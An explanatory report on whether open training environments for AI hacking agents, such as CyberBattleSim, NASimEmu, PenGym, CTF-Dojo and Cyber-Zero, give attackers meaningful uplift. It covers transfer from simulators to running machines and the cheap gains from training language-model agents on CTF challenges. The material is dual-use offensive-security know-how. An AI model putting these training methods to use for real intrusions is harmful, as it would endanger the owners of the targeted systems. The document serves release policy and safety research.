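# When open training environments for AI hacking agents become realistic enough to help attackers

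## Training environments, realism and help to attackers

An AI hacking agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it run commands on a computer, look for weaknesses and exploit them. Security researchers build these agents to find flaws before criminals do. AI companies and governments test them to learn how much damage attackers could do with a new model. Breaking into other people's systems is a crime, so most of this work takes place in simulators, hacking puzzles, copies of vulnerable programs and imitation company networks. Each of these is called an environment, meaning the software in which an agent acts, observes the results and receives a score.

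Researchers often publish their environments for free so that others can check results and compare models. An environment that closely resembles a real network gives a better measure of what an agent could do to one, but it may also give an attacker a better place to train an agent. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for whether language models refuse dangerous hacking requests, acknowledges that malicious users could practise on its environments, but considers this unlikely. It is an open question how realistic an environment must be before this risk should change a decision to publish, and much of the difficulty is in defining "realistic" and "help".

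### The loop between agent and environment

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give the standard account of how a training environment works, drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. At each step the agent selects an action, such as scanning a machine, and the environment returns an observation of part of the network's current state and a numerical reward. Their examples come from defence. A typical scheme subtracts 2 when an attacker compromises a machine, subtracts 1 when the defender restores one, since restoring has drawbacks of its own, and adds 0.1 when the defender does nothing.

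During training, an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) so as to raise the expected sum of future rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ = 0.9 and a defender leaves the network alone twice and then loses a machine, its discounted total is 0.1 + 0.09 − 1.62, or −1.43. If restoring a machine at the second step would have prevented the loss, the total becomes 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.081, or about −0.72, so training pushes the defender towards restoring. For an attacking agent built on a language model, the observation is usually the text that the last command printed, and the action is the next command. The reward may be just 1 for success and 0 for failure.

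A test uses the same loop as training, except that the model stays fixed while researchers record its score. So an environment built to measure how dangerous a model is already contains the tasks and automatic scoring needed for training.

### From abstract simulator to cyber range

Training environments differ in how much of a real system they include. A simulation, such as Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, computes the effects of actions from rules, so agents never attack a real program. An emulation runs real software. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory supported a family of environments that spans most of this range. Hicks and colleagues describe Yawning Titan as a deliberately abstract simulator, PrimAITE as a more detailed one, Imaginary Yak as an emulation, and PalisAIDE as running on virtual machines and physical hardware.

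Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) usually run real software too, but not much of it. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the work of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests new models, Ghanem (2025) explains that a string of characters, the flag, sits on a vulnerable server, and whoever retrieves it gets the points. Marking only requires comparing two strings. Ghanem objects that most CTFs involve only Linux servers on a small network where every machine can reach every other, with few false trails and hardly ever a monitoring system to avoid. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), adds that competition challenges are small puzzles meant to be solvable and entertaining, so a score on them does not translate directly into an ability to exploit real flaws.

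Other environments replace the puzzle with a program that people use. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests agents against isolated copies of 13 open-source mobile applications. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) lists MHBench among the environments closest to operational networks. MHBench spreads real, known vulnerabilities over several machines, but it doesn't simulate users doing their work.

A cyber range is a network of many running machines. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one named "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four subnetworks and involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Even this range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A later range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2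 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

These types do not quite form a single scale of realism. Realism here means how closely an environment matches the real systems it represents in the respects that matter to an attack, and an environment can match them in some of those respects but not others. Hicks and colleagues divide the differences between an environment and reality into a virtualisation gap, which concerns the machines, users and opponents, and a modelling gap, which concerns the observations, actions, timing and rewards through which the agent interacts with them. An environment may run entirely genuine software and still give the agent information that nobody on a real network would have.

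The link between realism and harm is transfer, the degree to which something learned in one setting still works in another. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in computer security, warns that agents trained in oversimplified environments may learn policies that fail in real ones. The British programme transferred a defensive agent from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE with some success, but only after considerable engineering. Both pieces of evidence come from work aimed at useful security systems. They make it plausible that a very abstract simulator gives an attacker little help, but neither measures that help.

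### Uplift

An attacker who downloads a new environment could already do a good deal without it. The help that the environment gives is only the difference, and the usual word for that difference is uplift:

uplift = success with the environment − success with the best available alternatives

Success here means the share of a set of test tasks that the attacker completes. The comparison is fair only if both success rates are measured for the same attacker, with the same time and money, on tasks that appeared in neither body of training material.

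The idea comes from marginal risk, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines as the additional risk that openly released models bring relative to older technology, closed models or another stated reference point. RAND, a research institute, applied the same kind of comparison to people in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which compared participants with and without AI tools.

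To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose an agent trained in a new environment solves 30% of unseen tasks, and the same agent trained on existing public material solves 24%. The uplift is 6 percentage points. Now suppose better models become free to download. The table shows the uplift in three later situations, also invented.

| Situation | With the environment | Best alternative | Uplift |
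|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
| A better free model appears | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| A still better free model appears | 33% | 33% | 0 points |
| Attackers train that last model in the environment | 45% | 33% | 12 points |

In the third situation the old agent still solves only 30%, but an attacker who has the environment can use the new model instead, so the uplift is zero rather than negative. The last row, which people tend to forget, assumes that training on older public material adds nothing to the new model's 33%. Progress in free models shrinks the uplift from an agent trained last year, but it may increase the uplift from the environment itself if a stronger model learns more from the same practice.

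The baseline moves quickly. UK AISI found that the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, performed about as well on its hacking tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that publicly available agents solved challenges that had defeated most people using the chatbots of 2025, each in under an hour. An uplift figure therefore needs a date, because a year-old figure may rest on a comparison that no longer applies to any attacker.

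Measuring the uplift also requires a large enough test. If the 30% and the 24% each came from 100 tasks, and the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.24 × 0.76/100), or about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 6-point uplift. With 1,000 tasks each, the standard error would fall to about 2 points.

Even a precise figure measures success on tasks, not damage in the world. The U.S. AI Safety Institute sketches one way to estimate damage from task success. If a model automates work that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker could in theory mount 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks, an added risk of 0.25 times the baseline. The institute warns that the true relation is unlikely to be this simple, because additional targets may be harder to break into, or cheaper attacks may draw in more attackers. An estimate of added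 risk also does not settle whether to publish. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* states that its framework cannot weigh the added risk against the benefits of release.

Researchers mostly argue from the baseline without measuring it. *HackWorld* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on web applications, gives the public availability of similar frameworks as one reason for its release. The *MobileCybench* researchers weighed the dual-use problem as two earlier benchmark teams had, and followed their choice to release. This is partly reasonable, since a near copy of something free can hardly add much. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Ten environments could each add 2 points over what was already available and together add 20, without any of the ten decisions looking careless. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) criticizes a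 related gap in current model evaluations, most of which still make no systematic comparison with existing tools.

### Environments, solutions and trained agents

Releasing a benchmark can mean releasing the environment, solutions to its tasks, an agent trained in it, or some combination of these. The environment consists of the machines or programs under attack and the code that scores the agent. Solutions include reference exploits and records of successful attempts. The trained agent may be the model's parameters, the code that connects a model to its tools, or both.

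Training environments, solutions to their tasks and trained agents help an attacker in different ways. Someone who obtains only the environment must still supply a model, computing power and the skill to train it. A solution saves that effort but applies to only one flaw, and it matters most while real systems still contain that flaw. An agent is already trained, but its usefulness elsewhere depends on how well its skills transfer to other systems.

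Researchers do separate these artifacts when they publish. The *MobileCybench* team found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities while building and running their benchmark. They released the application environments and the benchmark's 495 executable probes, but reference vulnerabilities for only five flaws, all already public. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), the researchers withhold solutions to specific flaws while disclosure to the software's maintainers is pending, and accept that this makes the study harder for outsiders to rerun. The *CyberDualEval* team released their benchmark and code only for authorised safety research, and did not release any trained model.

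Developers also release the agents themselves. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), an audit of research on attacking agents, counts at least 21 prototypes, 39% of its sample, with public source code. The released code may not include a specially trained model, so the figure does not show how much training in any environment was passed on with it. A position paper, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), treats the trained agent as the main danger. It argues that distribution should depend on the agent's measured competence and that the agent should stay inside audited, controlled environments.

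### Misuse and contamination

Some environments are kept private to preserve their value as tests, not because anyone judged them dangerous. A model that has read a test's contents during training may score well without having the skill, a problem known as contamination. CTF players like to publish their solutions, and Ghanem points out that the answers to public challenges are in effect already online. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, develops most of its challenges in-house to avoid this.

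Preventing contamination can justify keeping test data secret even when misuse is barely a concern. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme at the US standards agency that withholds its test data from model developers, with the stated purpose of keeping the data out of training sets. The initial subjects are quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

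The two reasons for keeping an environment private, contamination and misuse, call for different measures. Holding back some tasks, or replacing them once they leak, may be enough to deal with contamination, but replacing tasks does nothing about the copies that attackers already have. Over time, the two reasons can even support opposite decisions about keeping an environment private, since a contaminated environment is a poor test but may still be a good place to practise. A private environment is therefore evidence of a judgement about danger only if its owner has given danger as the reason.

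### What a threshold would need

A threshold is a stated level of a measured quantity at which a release decision changes. To be usable, it needs a quantity, a level, someone with the authority to decide, and a consequence that follows from the decision. Under an invented rule with all four parts, a review board restricts an environment to approved users if an independent laboratory finds that it gives more than 5 points of uplift. The environment in the earlier example, at 6 points, would stay restricted. It would qualify for open release once the best alternative reached 28%, even with no change to its code, and would become restricted again if attackers could use it to improve a stronger model. However, a test with 100 tasks could not reliably distinguish 6 points from 5.

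That rule sets a limit on uplift. A realism threshold would instead limit how closely the environment resembles real systems. A reviewer could apply it without training a hacking agent to measure uplift, but it assumes that the chosen measure of realism tracks uplift closely enough. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a similar tradeoff in rules for models. The amount of computation used in training is the easiest quantity to measure, but more of it does not always mean more risk. Counting the machines in a cyber range would probably have the same weakness.

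The Frontier Model Forum collects the developers' own thresholds for hacking ability, which are expressed in words rather than numbers and apply to models. Amazon's is close to the uplift formula because it depends on whether a model gives a moderately skilled person material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", but it does not quantify "material". The Forum acknowledges that each developer must use its own judgement to interpret words such as "significant", and suggests that agreement on their meaning would be useful.

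A limited search found no public body, laboratory or publication venue that sets a numerical realism threshold for training environments. The search consisted of one web query and one query of the preprint archive arXiv for rules on releasing such environments. It did not cover the texts of export-control law, EU documents or the venues' own rule pages, so a threshold may still exist.

Some qualitative rules exist. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that researchers should not openly publish a model capable of sabotaging critical infrastructure on its own. This rule applies to trained agents. *KaliBench* (2026), a benchmark of skill with security tools, reproduces a checklist that includes whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The accompanying guidelines acknowledge that effective safeguards are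 difficult and call for a good-faith effort. They do not specify how to measure the risk or what level counts as high.

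## CyberBattleSim: keeping the simulation abstract

In April 2021 Microsoft released the source code of CyberBattleSim, a simulator in which agents practise spreading through a company network after a break-in. Microsoft justified the release partly on the grounds that the simulation was too abstract for anyone to use its agents directly on a real network. Researchers have since run experiments that help show how much protection this abstraction offers.

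### A network as a graph

CyberBattleSim represents a network as a graph whose nodes stand for computers. Each node has a numerical value and a list of properties, such as its operating system and the programs it runs. The scenario's designer plants vulnerabilities in the nodes. Each vulnerability has a precondition, a probability of success and an outcome. The precondition is a true-or-false formula about the node's properties. The outcome might be a leaked password, the discovery of another node, or control of the machine.

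The attacking agent starts with one node and can act only from nodes it owns. It can attack the node it is on, attack another node remotely, or connect to another node. It sees only the parts of the network it has discovered. When it takes over a node, it receives that node's value as a reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network consists of a laptop, a file server worth 10 points and a database worth 100. The attacking agent starts on the laptop, which has a vulnerability that always succeeds and whose outcome is "leaks the file server's password". The agent uses it, connects to the file server and collects 10 points. The database has a vulnerability whose precondition, that the machine runs an outdated program, is met. Each attempt to exploit it succeeds with probability 0.5, so the agent needs two attempts on average. It therefore owns the whole network after about four actions,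 with 110 points.

In this sequence, the simulator checks a formula, draws a random number and changes a node's status from "not owned" to "owned". It uses no real passwords or programs. After thousands of rounds, the agent has learned which listed action tends to earn a reward in which situation, but not how to carry out that action on a real machine.

Microsoft also supplied a simple defender, which detects attacks with preset probabilities and wipes and reinstalls the infected machines. Suppose the defender in the example has a 10% chance of catching the attacker after each action, and one detection ends the attack. The attacker's chance of taking the database is then

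0.9² × 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74

The first factor is the chance of getting through the first two actions undetected. The fraction is the chance that an attempt on the database succeeds before the defender detects the agent, however many attempts that takes. Every wasted action gives the defender another opportunity to catch the agent, so an agent trained against this defender learns to prefer short routes.

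The simulation's defender does not learn. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a paper on a newer simulator, notes that the original CyberBattleSim had no interface through which a defending agent could act. Microsoft hoped the toolkit would lead to better defences, but the version it released could train only attackers. Other researchers later added a defender that learns, according to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025).

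In one of Microsoft's demonstration networks, the best possible attack takes about 20 actions, and people needed about 50 on their first attempt. On a separate benchmark, some learning algorithms gradually reached human level. Microsoft also found that an agent trained on a 4-node network did very well on a 10-node network with the same structure, though this shows transfer only between simulated networks.

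### The argument from abstraction

Microsoft wrote that the simulator's "highly abstract nature prohibits direct application to real-world systems", and that this safeguards against malicious use of the agents. In the same passage, it named realism as a potential area for improvement. It called the simplifications, such as the lack of real network traffic, significant limitations that outside contributors could address. It also asked how to do this kind of research safely while preventing malicious use, but did not answer.

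The argument is sound for the software as released, since no real computer would respond to "action 3 on node 2". But the abstraction prevents only direct use. Someone could write a program that translates each simulated action into real commands and translates the results back, or change the simulator itself, since its code is public. Microsoft could prevent neither, and it had invited contributors to change the simulator, which would improve the research tool but also weaken the safeguard.

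A translator would not be enough, though, because the agent's strategy must also transfer. Three research groups had reported experiments on this transfer by 2024.

### Connecting simulators to running machines

Five months after Microsoft's release, *CyGIL* (2021) described a training environment where agents worked on emulated networks instead of simulated ones, using the same tools as professional security testers. Training this way was realistic but slow, because every action took as long as it would on a real network. Much of the later research tried to combine the speed of simulation with the realism of emulation.

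In *NASimEmu*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) built on NASim, an older open-source simulator that is also abstract. They objected that existing simulators made it impossible to use the trained agents on real systems, and cited Microsoft's own admission that CyberBattleSim was too simple for that. So they added an emulator that accepts the same actions as the simulator and returns the same kind of observations. They trained an agent only in simulation, then placed it in an emulated network of 10 virtual machines, including a router and the attacker's own machine. It reached the sensitive data within 17 steps. A few actions failed for reasons the simulator does not model, such as unreliable connections, and the agent repeated them.

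A single successful run by Janisch and colleagues shows that an agent trained on abstract rules can work on running machines, but not how often it will. That is too little evidence for their conclusion that their simulation was realistic. The conditions were also favourable, because the agent had trained on networks of the same design, the machines were deliberately vulnerable, and nobody was defending them.

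A Canadian defence research team worked in the opposite direction, from running machines to the simulator. In *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) agreed with Microsoft that agents trained in abstract simulators cannot transfer to a real network. They pointed out that a simulator may offer a single "network discovery" action where a human attacker would choose among more than 10. So they let an agent act in an emulated network, recorded what happened, and automatically generated a simulator from the records. The simulator had the same actions as the emulator, so no translator was needed.

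Training in the emulator alone had taken between 7 and 20 days. In the generated simulator, three algorithms learned the best attack in about 6 to 26 minutes on average. Those times exclude collecting enough records to generate the simulator, which took roughly as long as training an agent in the emulator. Ten days of random actions did not produce enough. Li and colleagues then alternated between the two environments, which cut the total to about 37 hours, nearly all of it in the emulator. The final agent followed the best route in all 50 of its test runs on the emulated network.

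Fifty runs are much better evidence than one. But the simulator was a copy of the network used in the tests, so the result does not show what the agent would do on a network it had never seen. To repeat the method, an attacker would need either long access to the target or a close copy of it.

The most informative comparison is in *Realistic Pentesting Training Framework for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, 2024), which presents PenGym, a framework that recreates NASim's practice networks with running machines. Nguyen trained agents in NASim, in a version of NASim with its logical errors corrected, and in PenGym, then tested them all both in simulation and on the running machines. The table gives the results for the largest network, as ranges across two learning algorithms. A trial failed if the agent had not succeeded within 2,000 steps.

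| Training environment | Success in simulation | Success on running machines | Average steps on running machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.2 of 10 | 1,983 to 2,000 |
| Corrected simulator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 26 to 31 |
| Running machines | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 23 to 25 |
| No training (tries every action) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 681 |

The original simulator's agents mostly failed on running machines because some of its rules were wrong, not because the rules were abstract. Those agents were perfect in simulation and almost useless on running machines, which seems to support Microsoft's reasoning. But the corrected simulator was still a simulator, and its agents succeeded every time. On the smallest network even the uncorrected simulator was good enough, and its agents needed about 7 steps both in simulation and on running machines. A developer who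 relies on abstraction as a safeguard may be relying on mistakes that somebody else can fix.

PenGym's agents had a modest advantage. The earlier *PenGym* paper (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported that agents trained on running machines took an average of 7.72 steps to reach the goal, compared with 11.95 for those trained in simulation. Training on running machines also no longer took days. With the largest network and the more demanding algorithm, it took about 17,000 seconds, compared with 14,000 in simulation.

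The last row of the table shows that an untrained program that just tried every action also succeeded in all ten trials. By the formula given earlier, training in any of these environments therefore gave no uplift in success rate. It did make attacks faster, as the trained agents finished in 6 to 8 minutes and the untrained program took 42. That difference hardly matters on a network with no defender, but if each step carried a 1% risk of detection, an attack of 25 steps would go unnoticed 78% of the time and one of 681 steps about 0.1% of the time. A test without a defender can therefore miss most of the benefit of training to an attacker.

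Janisch and colleagues published NASimEmu as open source, and AlphaGalileo's *Towards a Safe Society 5.0*, a press release from Nguyen's institute, announced that PenGym was open source too. Software that connects agents trained in NASim to running machines is therefore free to download. The press release presents PenGym's greater realism as an advantage and does not mention misuse.

### What has followed since 2025

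None of the three projects used CyberBattleSim, and its own agents have remained harder to transfer to real networks. *Mind the Gap* (late 2024) still described both CyberBattleSim and NASim as "highly abstract and unrealistic". The 2025 survey listed using CyberBattleSim's agents on real networks as a key challenge.

Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) have come closest so far. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, they trained an agent in CyberWheel and tested it, without retraining, in two other simulators, CyberBattleSim and NetSecGame. They used a translation layer to express each simulator's observations and actions in terms of common stages of an attack. This raised the agent's success rate from 13.5% to 47.4% in NetSecGame, which resembles CyberWheel. But the agent failed to take over a single machine in CyberBattleSim, which is less similar. After they added a second, learned component that aligned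 the data from CyberWheel and CyberBattleSim, the agent won all 20 test episodes in CyberBattleSim.

So incompatible simulator designs are a smaller obstacle than they look. But these agents moved into CyberBattleSim, not out of it, and the evidence about running machines is also weak. Saika and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the mix of action types used by a transferred agent with the mix used by an agent that ran on the emulator. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. It was about 0.09 for the transferred agents and 0.11 for an agent without the translation. This measure ignores the order of the actions and whether they worked, so an agent could score 0 without breaking into anything. The paper leaves full tests on an emulated network to future work and calls direct emulation "an open challenge".

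The largest recent test of transfer from a simulator to running machines concerns defence. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained defenders in a simulator and then had them defend a network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker targeted the network for two hours at a time, and the defenders could shut machines down or cut them off. The score counted harm from both the attack and the defender's own disruptions, so closer to zero is better. The table shows average scores from episodes in which simulated employees were also using the network.

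| Defender | Attacker on a direct route | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,883 | −10,875 |
| Follows a fixed rule | −9,525 | −12,157 |
| Trained agent | −13,205 | −14,270 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | −5,812 | −8,597 |
| People | −2,956 | −2,875 |

The first trained agent did worse than no defence at all. Employees' ordinary work set off false alarms, and the agent responded by shutting down machines that nobody had attacked. A second agent was trained in simulation with random false alarms. It did better than the fixed rule against both attackers and better than doing nothing against the more wide-ranging one, although its results varied a lot from run to run. Only five people took part, but they did far better than either agent against the wide-ranging attacker. Some of what an agent learns in an abstract simulator evidently carries over to a large network,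 but how much depends on details that a reviewer could easily overlook.

Nyberg and colleagues published the abstract part of the experiment, which consists of the simulator, the training scenarios and the recorded data. They state that they cannot publicly share access to the more realistic part, the cyber range and the automated attacker, which makes the study hard to replicate.

*SoK*, the review of reinforcement learning in security, checked 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 kinds of methodological error and found an average of 5.8 per paper. The reviewers judged the environment contrived or overly simple in 12 papers, partly so in another 15, and realistic enough in the other 39.

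The review also includes an experiment on how simplified training affects an agent's abilities. The researchers trained one agent only on web programs that do not filter their input and another on a mixture of programs with and without filters. Both agents found about 89% of the vulnerabilities in the unfiltered programs. In the filtered programs, the agent with the simpler training found 29.8% and the other found 41.1%, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Simplified training seems to have reduced the agent's ability to find vulnerabilities in harder targets without eliminating it.

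*SoK* recommends that researchers train and test their agents in the most realistic environment feasible. Following this advice makes results more likely to hold up, but it also removes the abstraction that Microsoft had counted as a safeguard.

### The same argument in 2026

Developers still use abstraction to justify releasing their simulators. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) presents an open-source simulator that trains both attackers and defenders on generated networks with 15 to 30 active machines. According to its responsible-use statement, the software contains no working exploit code and cannot act on real systems. Attacks succeed with a probability derived from the vulnerability's severity score, and the catalogue numbers of real vulnerabilities serve only as labels. The statement concludes that the trained attackers "confer no real-world offensive capability". It also forbids users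 to connect the environment to production infrastructure and refers them to a datasheet on its intended uses and limitations.

Anyone can check the code for exploits, but the conclusion about offensive capability concerns what people could do with a trained agent after adding their own software. NASimEmu's simulator did not execute exploits either, and its agent still reached the sensitive data once Janisch and colleagues had connected it to an emulator. Jankowski does not report testing that conclusion. The paper's limitations section is more careful: nobody has validated the simulation against real networks, and results do not transfer to operational systems "without further study".

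NetForge RL may well be hard to connect to anything real. Agents cannot move even between its full version and its faster, reduced version, because the two present the network differently. But Jankowski plans to compare the simulation with real networks to close the gap between them. If that succeeds, the simulator would be more useful to defenders, but it would also weaken the statement's main reason for calling the simulator safe. The ban on production systems would then offer little protection, because it is only an instruction and, as worded, does not cover a private copy of a network.

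### A barrier that others can remove

Abstraction is not a lasting barrier, because a developer can keep real software out of a simulator but cannot stop other people from connecting the simulator to real software. Researchers have done this for NASim at least twice, though none of the studies discussed here did it with an agent trained in CyberBattleSim. The remaining obstacles, such as mismatched software versions and delayed results, are engineering problems, and nothing in the published work suggests that they are permanent. A rule that allowed the release of any environment that runs no real code would be easy to apply, but it would have to account for the connecting software that is already public and any that appears later.

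Microsoft may still have been right to publish, though not for the reason it gave. Anyone who connects an abstract simulator to running machines must supply a working tool for every simulated action. Those tools carry out the break-in, and the agent only chooses what to do next. In Nguyen's tests, the agent's choices saved about half an hour compared with trying everything. This suggests that the agent gives attackers little extra help, although the tests used practice networks without defenders, where good choices matter least.

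Attackers also have a better alternative to CyberBattleSim than they did in 2021. Saika and colleagues note that agents built on language models can reason about new attack scenarios without retraining, though they sometimes refuse to continue partway through an attack. An attacker with such a model has less use for an agent trained in an abstract simulator, so the uplift from CyberBattleSim has probably shrunk, even though the connection to real machines has become easier to build.

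## What training on open hacking challenges adds

Unlike CyberBattleSim's agents, an agent built on a language model writes its own commands, so practising on real software might also teach it to carry out the break-in. But newer models are better at hacking even before anyone trains them for it, so measuring what an environment adds requires comparing the same model's scores before and after training. Since 2025 several research teams have done this, often training the model on CTF challenges, and have tested it on tasks it had not practised.

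### Two ways of training the same models

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented 658 running challenges in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, and they describe the collection as the first large one built for training. The challenges come from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. About a third are cryptography puzzles, and only 21 involve websites. All 658 were already public in an archive that Arizona State University maintains for teaching. Getting one to run could take an expert an hour, and the team, mostly at Amazon, wrote software that does it automatically.

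A month earlier, the same five researchers had published *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method that needs no running challenges. It started from 6,188 write-ups, the step-by-step solutions that CTF players post after a competition. One language model simulated the contestant, and another simulated the computer by generating plausible output for each command.

In both experiments, the team trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested them on the same 323 challenges from other collections. Of these, 91 are at high-school level, 192 are at university level and 40 come from professional competitions. The table shows the share solved.

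| Model size (billions of parameters) | No extra training | Trained with CTF-Dojo | Trained with Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Practice evidently has an effect separate from model size. Without extra training, the largest model scored 8.7 points higher than the smallest, which was a quarter of its size. Training on CTF-Dojo raised the largest model's score by a further 9.9 points, slightly more than the difference associated with size. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of that gain would be about 3.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the gain amounts to about 32 additional challenges, of which half were at high-school level and only five were from professional competitions.

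The gain over the untrained model also overstates the uplift for attackers who could already run a better one. The 486 successful attempts used for CTF-Dojo's training came from two other open-weight models. The better of these, DeepSeek-V3, solved 30.3% of the test challenges with no extra training. For an attacker who could run DeepSeek-V3, the trained Qwen3 model was an improvement of 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. An attacker with only enough hardware for the smaller Qwen3 model would have gained more. Zhuo and colleagues did not train DeepSeek-V3 on the challenges, so their results do not show how much the strongest free model of the time could have learned from that training.

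Both papers acknowledge that criminals could use the work and that it makes it easier to train agents to carry out attacks, but they argue that open research with suitable safeguards strengthens security overall. Both projects have released software. The instructions for *Training Software Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* explain how to download the university's archive and run a program that turns it into environments. Amazon Science's *Cyber-Zero* repository contains the code for generating training examples, the agent software and repaired copies of the three test collections. The licence for both forbids commercial use, but this is unlikely to deter criminals.

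The trained models are harder to find. On Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, the entry for *Cyber-Zero* (2025) lists no linked model or dataset. The paper's impact statement does not mention withholding anything, so the absence is weak evidence that anyone judged the models too dangerous to publish. The published gains have also changed. The current papers give 9.9 points for CTF-Dojo and 11.4 for Cyber-Zero, but both repositories still list larger gains, up to 11.6 and 13.1 points respectively.

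### What follows if no environment is needed

Cyber-Zero did better than CTF-Dojo at every model size, though its 1.5-point lead at the largest size is too small to mean much. The results give no sign that running software was necessary. On these tests, an attacker who already had Cyber-Zero's method would have gained nothing measurable from CTF-Dojo, so a rule that kept CTF-Dojo private while leaving the write-ups online would have had little effect.

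This is a problem for a realism threshold. Training with an imaginary computer produced the larger gain, even though one would score close to zero on any measure based on real programs or real networks. At least for CTF puzzles, realism in that sense does not track uplift.

The one clear advantage of running challenges was that models learned from fewer examples. CTF-Dojo's models used 486 and Cyber-Zero's used 9,464, about 19 times as many. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that real execution makes training data more efficient, which is plausible, though they did not compare the two methods with equal numbers of examples. The difference might matter to an attacker short of computing power, but not to one with enough to generate thousands of imaginary sessions.

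This result may not hold for every environment. Cyber-Zero works because CTF players have spent years publishing their solutions to thousands of puzzles, and no comparable library exists for company networks. A model that imitates a computer may also get details wrong, and the method cannot check whether an attack would have succeeded on a real machine. Zhuo and colleagues found that more varied training helped less on professional challenges than on high-school ones, and suggested that unverified examples may not capture the reasoning that complex problems require. Environments imitated by a model could therefore be a good substitute for simple public puzzles but a poor one for a detailed cyber range, although none of these studies tested them as a substitute for a range.

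The *Cyber-Zero* experiments also suggest that it matters which tasks a model practices. A 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained as an agent to fix ordinary software bugs solved 12.7% of the hacking challenges, while a general model of the same family and size solved 23.2%. Training on the write-ups raised the bug-fixing model's score to 26.3%.

### When the model learns from its own attempts

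Part of the gain from CTF-Dojo may have come from the models that supplied the successful attempts, since a weaker model can learn by copying a stronger one. Models that learned without such help are better evidence of what the environment itself contributes.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small scale in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They let an agent attempt 54 challenges from a high-school competition, trained its model on the 33 successful attempts, and tested it on 36 other challenges from the same competition. The trained model did better than the original, with no help from a stronger model, but the practice and test challenges were closely related.

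The paper's better-known result is that an attacker with eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, could raise the agent's success by more than 40%, from 58% to above 81%, at a cost of less than $36. The largest gain came from letting the agent revise its instructions after each failure and try again, not from training. The figure therefore compares a single attempt with several. It shows that a test which allows only one attempt can seriously underestimate an agent, but it does not measure what the agent learned from practice.

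An environment could also help an attacker by allowing retries. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that return to their original state after a failed attempt from targets that don't, such as a login page that locks an account. The real target may allow only one attempt, but an attacker can practice on a downloaded copy without limit and, if the copy is close enough, make all the mistakes there. This benefit depends on realism, unlike the general improvement that Cyber-Zero achieved. Wei and colleagues published their code and argue that evaluators should measure what an attacker could achieve within a stated computing budget.

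The cleanest result so far is from a narrower task, privilege escalation, in which someone with a limited account on a computer tries to gain full control of it. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on automatically generated practice machines. They removed every password, file location and program that would give away an answer in the test. Across 12 test scenarios with 10 attempts at each, the model succeeded in 40.8% of attempts before training and 93.3% after it. Training the final model cost an estimated $121.

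The team trained the model in two stages, which helps separate the environment's effect from the teacher's. The model reached 79.2% by learning from a stronger model's attempts, then gained the remaining 14.1 points through trial and error on the practice machines, with no teacher. Most of this second gain came from two scenarios in which the model had been running out of time, but it is still good evidence that an environment can improve an agent beyond what it learns by imitation.

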